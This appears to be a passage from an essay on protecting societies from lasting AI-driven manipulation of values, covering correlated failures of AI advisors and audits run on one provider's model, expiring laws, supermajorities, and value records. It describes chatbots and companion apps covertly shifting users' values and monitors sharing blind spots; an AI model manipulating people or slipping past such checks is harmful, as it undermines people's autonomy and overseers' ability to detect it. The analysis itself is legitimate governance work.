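As an invented example, suppose the chance of lasting manipulation is 80% without any defense, and that limits, advisors and protection of shared information each halve the remaining chance. If they work independently, the chance falls to 10%, well below every threshold in the middle row of the table.

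The defenses may not work independently. In the woman's town, her advisor, the automated writer of correction notes and the regulator's classifier could all run on one company's model. If that model failed to detect coolness toward outsiders, all three would pass her chatbot, and their agreement would look like independent confirmation. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a compromised provider runs both the advisors and the information checks, making both fail. The chance of lasting manipulation is 40% in those cases and 10% in the others, or 16% on average. Half of that 16% comes from the cases with a compromised provider. If a compromised provider made lasting manipulation certain, the average would be 28%.

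A provider could manipulate people's values without malicious intent. *Risks from AI persuasion* describes a scenario in which companies respond to public pressure by having AI reply to misleading posts with context, then improve the replies based on how well they change minds. The result is very close to a system trained to persuade people of beliefs chosen by experts and authorities. If the same company also made the AI advisors people used, few would hear an independent objection.

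Other failures would weaken several defenses at once:

| Shared failure | What it weakens | What might limit the damage |
|---|---|---|
| One company's model behind many tools | Advisors, automated notes and audits | Separately trained models, tested on planted manipulation |
| A government that manipulates its own citizens | Courts, regulators and proof of personhood | Foreign researchers and a usable right to leave |
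| A one-sided selection of true stories | Legal claims, fact-checks and most filters | Contact with outsiders, and counts of what a source leaves out |
| Victims who are content | Complaints and voluntary advisors | Rules about methods that do not rely on complaints |

To guard against AI-enabled coups, Forethought recommends that military AI come from several providers and that several branches of government oversee it. The same precaution makes sense here. For example, a town could require the company auditing its chatbots to use a different model from the one most residents' advisors use. This would cost more, and models trained on similar data may still share blind spots, but the illustration suggests that it could help more than slightly improving each tool.

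Extra tools help least against a one-sided selection of true stories, because most of these tools wouldn't detect it. The main protection is then for people to meet those whom the stories leave out.

### Commitments between lock-in and openness

A society can also make commitments that are harder to change than ordinary laws but do not fix its values for good.

One option, proposed by Forethought, is for important new laws and institutions to expire after a set period, such as 20 years, unless someone reauthorizes them. The period could instead depend on how much computation AI systems have done, which might make more sense if AI packed decades of change into a few years. Thomas Jefferson similarly argued in a letter to James Madison that every constitution and law naturally expires after 19 years. A more recent precedent is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global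 network of communications satellites. Its founders began with interim agreements, and because these were temporary, other countries were more willing to join the United States. Negotiations for permanent agreements started after five years, and those agreements came into force four years later.

Expiry dates suit powers better than protections. A ban on covert conditioning that expired after twenty years might lapse just when attackers were strongest. Letting a government's emergency powers over information expire, while keeping the ban in force until it is repealed, would be safer. Even then, leaders can use a temporary power to gain a longer-lasting one, a process Forethought calls "lock-in escape velocity". The people who hold a power should therefore not decide whether to renew it. A randomly chosen assembly of citizens could decide instead, as long as the government did not also supply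 the assembly's AI advisors.

Supermajority requirements make manipulation harder. Suppose 35% of voters sincerely want to abolish a guarantee of foreign aid. A manipulator who converts a quarter of the others brings support to 51%, enough for a simple majority. If abolition required a two-thirds majority, the manipulator would have to convert nearly half of the others.

A delay between two votes would also help, because most of the AI's effect in the debating experiments faded within months. If a campaign raised support by 13 points before the first vote, perhaps only 2 of those points would remain a year later. An AI companion that renewed its influence every evening would lose much less of it, so delay is a better defense against short campaigns than against long relationships.

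Both requirements also protect bad values. If manipulators got their preferences into the constitution first, honest reformers would need a two-thirds majority to remove those preferences. A partial remedy is to make irreversible steps harder than reversible ones. A country could require two votes and a two-thirds majority to give an AI permanent instructions, but only a simple majority to suspend any instructions it had already given.

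A more promising approach is to protect the procedures by which people change their values, rather than the values themselves. These would include the freedom to criticize the government and the prevailing morality, the right to leave one's community, and a choice of advisors. This approach would not guarantee that the woman's donation continued, but it would prevent anyone from cutting her off from a friend who disagreed with her.

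Procedures are not neutral either. Someone who thinks scripture has already settled how people should live has little reason to protect criticism of scripture. A society would also have to define manipulation to decide whether the freedom to criticize covers covertly manipulative speech. Anyone who gained the power to rewrite the procedures could then rewrite everything else. The main advantage of procedures is that people with very different values can accept the same ones, because each group expects to need them at some point.

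A society could also keep records of its values. Every few years, researchers could ask a random sample of people what they care about and why, and store the answers in several countries. Later generations could compare these answers with their own views and investigate any large change that nobody could explain. The society could even store an AI trained to explain the values of its time. Forethought compares reloading the original constitutional AGI to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what they meant. Later generations could consult the stored AI without giving it any power to enforce its answers.

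With such records, people reflecting on whether they endorse their values could compare them with those held before the manipulation. The comparison would show that people had changed, but not whether they were right to change. A record from 1800 would include many values that people today are glad to have abandoned. Records can also be forged or quoted selectively, although keeping copies in several countries makes forgery harder. Because a record has no authority over anyone, people who dislike its contents have less reason to destroy it than they would have to repeal a law they disliked.

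### A public that repeals its own protections

Advocates of lock-in can make a strong reply that a manipulated public could undo or ignore all of these defenses. It could decline to renew a good rule, reach the two-thirds majority, wait out the delay, abolish the procedures and leave the records unread. All of this would be legal, and most voters would sincerely believe they were doing the right thing, so only a commitment that nobody can repeal would stop them.

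No version of the intermediate commitments fully answers this, because they can only make repeal less likely. But the earlier comparison was also about likelihood. To repeal a rule that requires two-thirds, manipulators have to hold a large majority through both votes, while friends, records and other countries make that harder. For the captured share in the recovery illustration to reach two-thirds, the capture rate would have to be twice the recovery rate. If companion apps could reach that ratio and also turn people against anyone who might help them recover, the commitments would fail.

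Repeal can also be reversed. A country that abolished foreign aid could restore it a generation later if its people came to care about strangers again. The loss becomes permanent when someone makes the new values unchangeable. The most valuable commitment is therefore one against permanently enforcing anybody's values, however good they seem. It is also one of the hardest to keep, since a power able to enforce a constitution forever could probably ignore an earlier promise not to. Making that promise unrepealable would be a narrow form of lock-in, and would need an enforcer that nobody could take over.

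Someone who believes that lasting manipulation is more likely than not, whatever the defenders do, can reasonably prefer lock-in to these defenses. But if manipulation comes first, the objection about repeal also counts against lock-in, because a public too manipulated to keep its protections is also too manipulated to choose its permanent values. If the woman voted in December on what an AGI should enforce forever, she would probably vote for the values the chatbot had given her.
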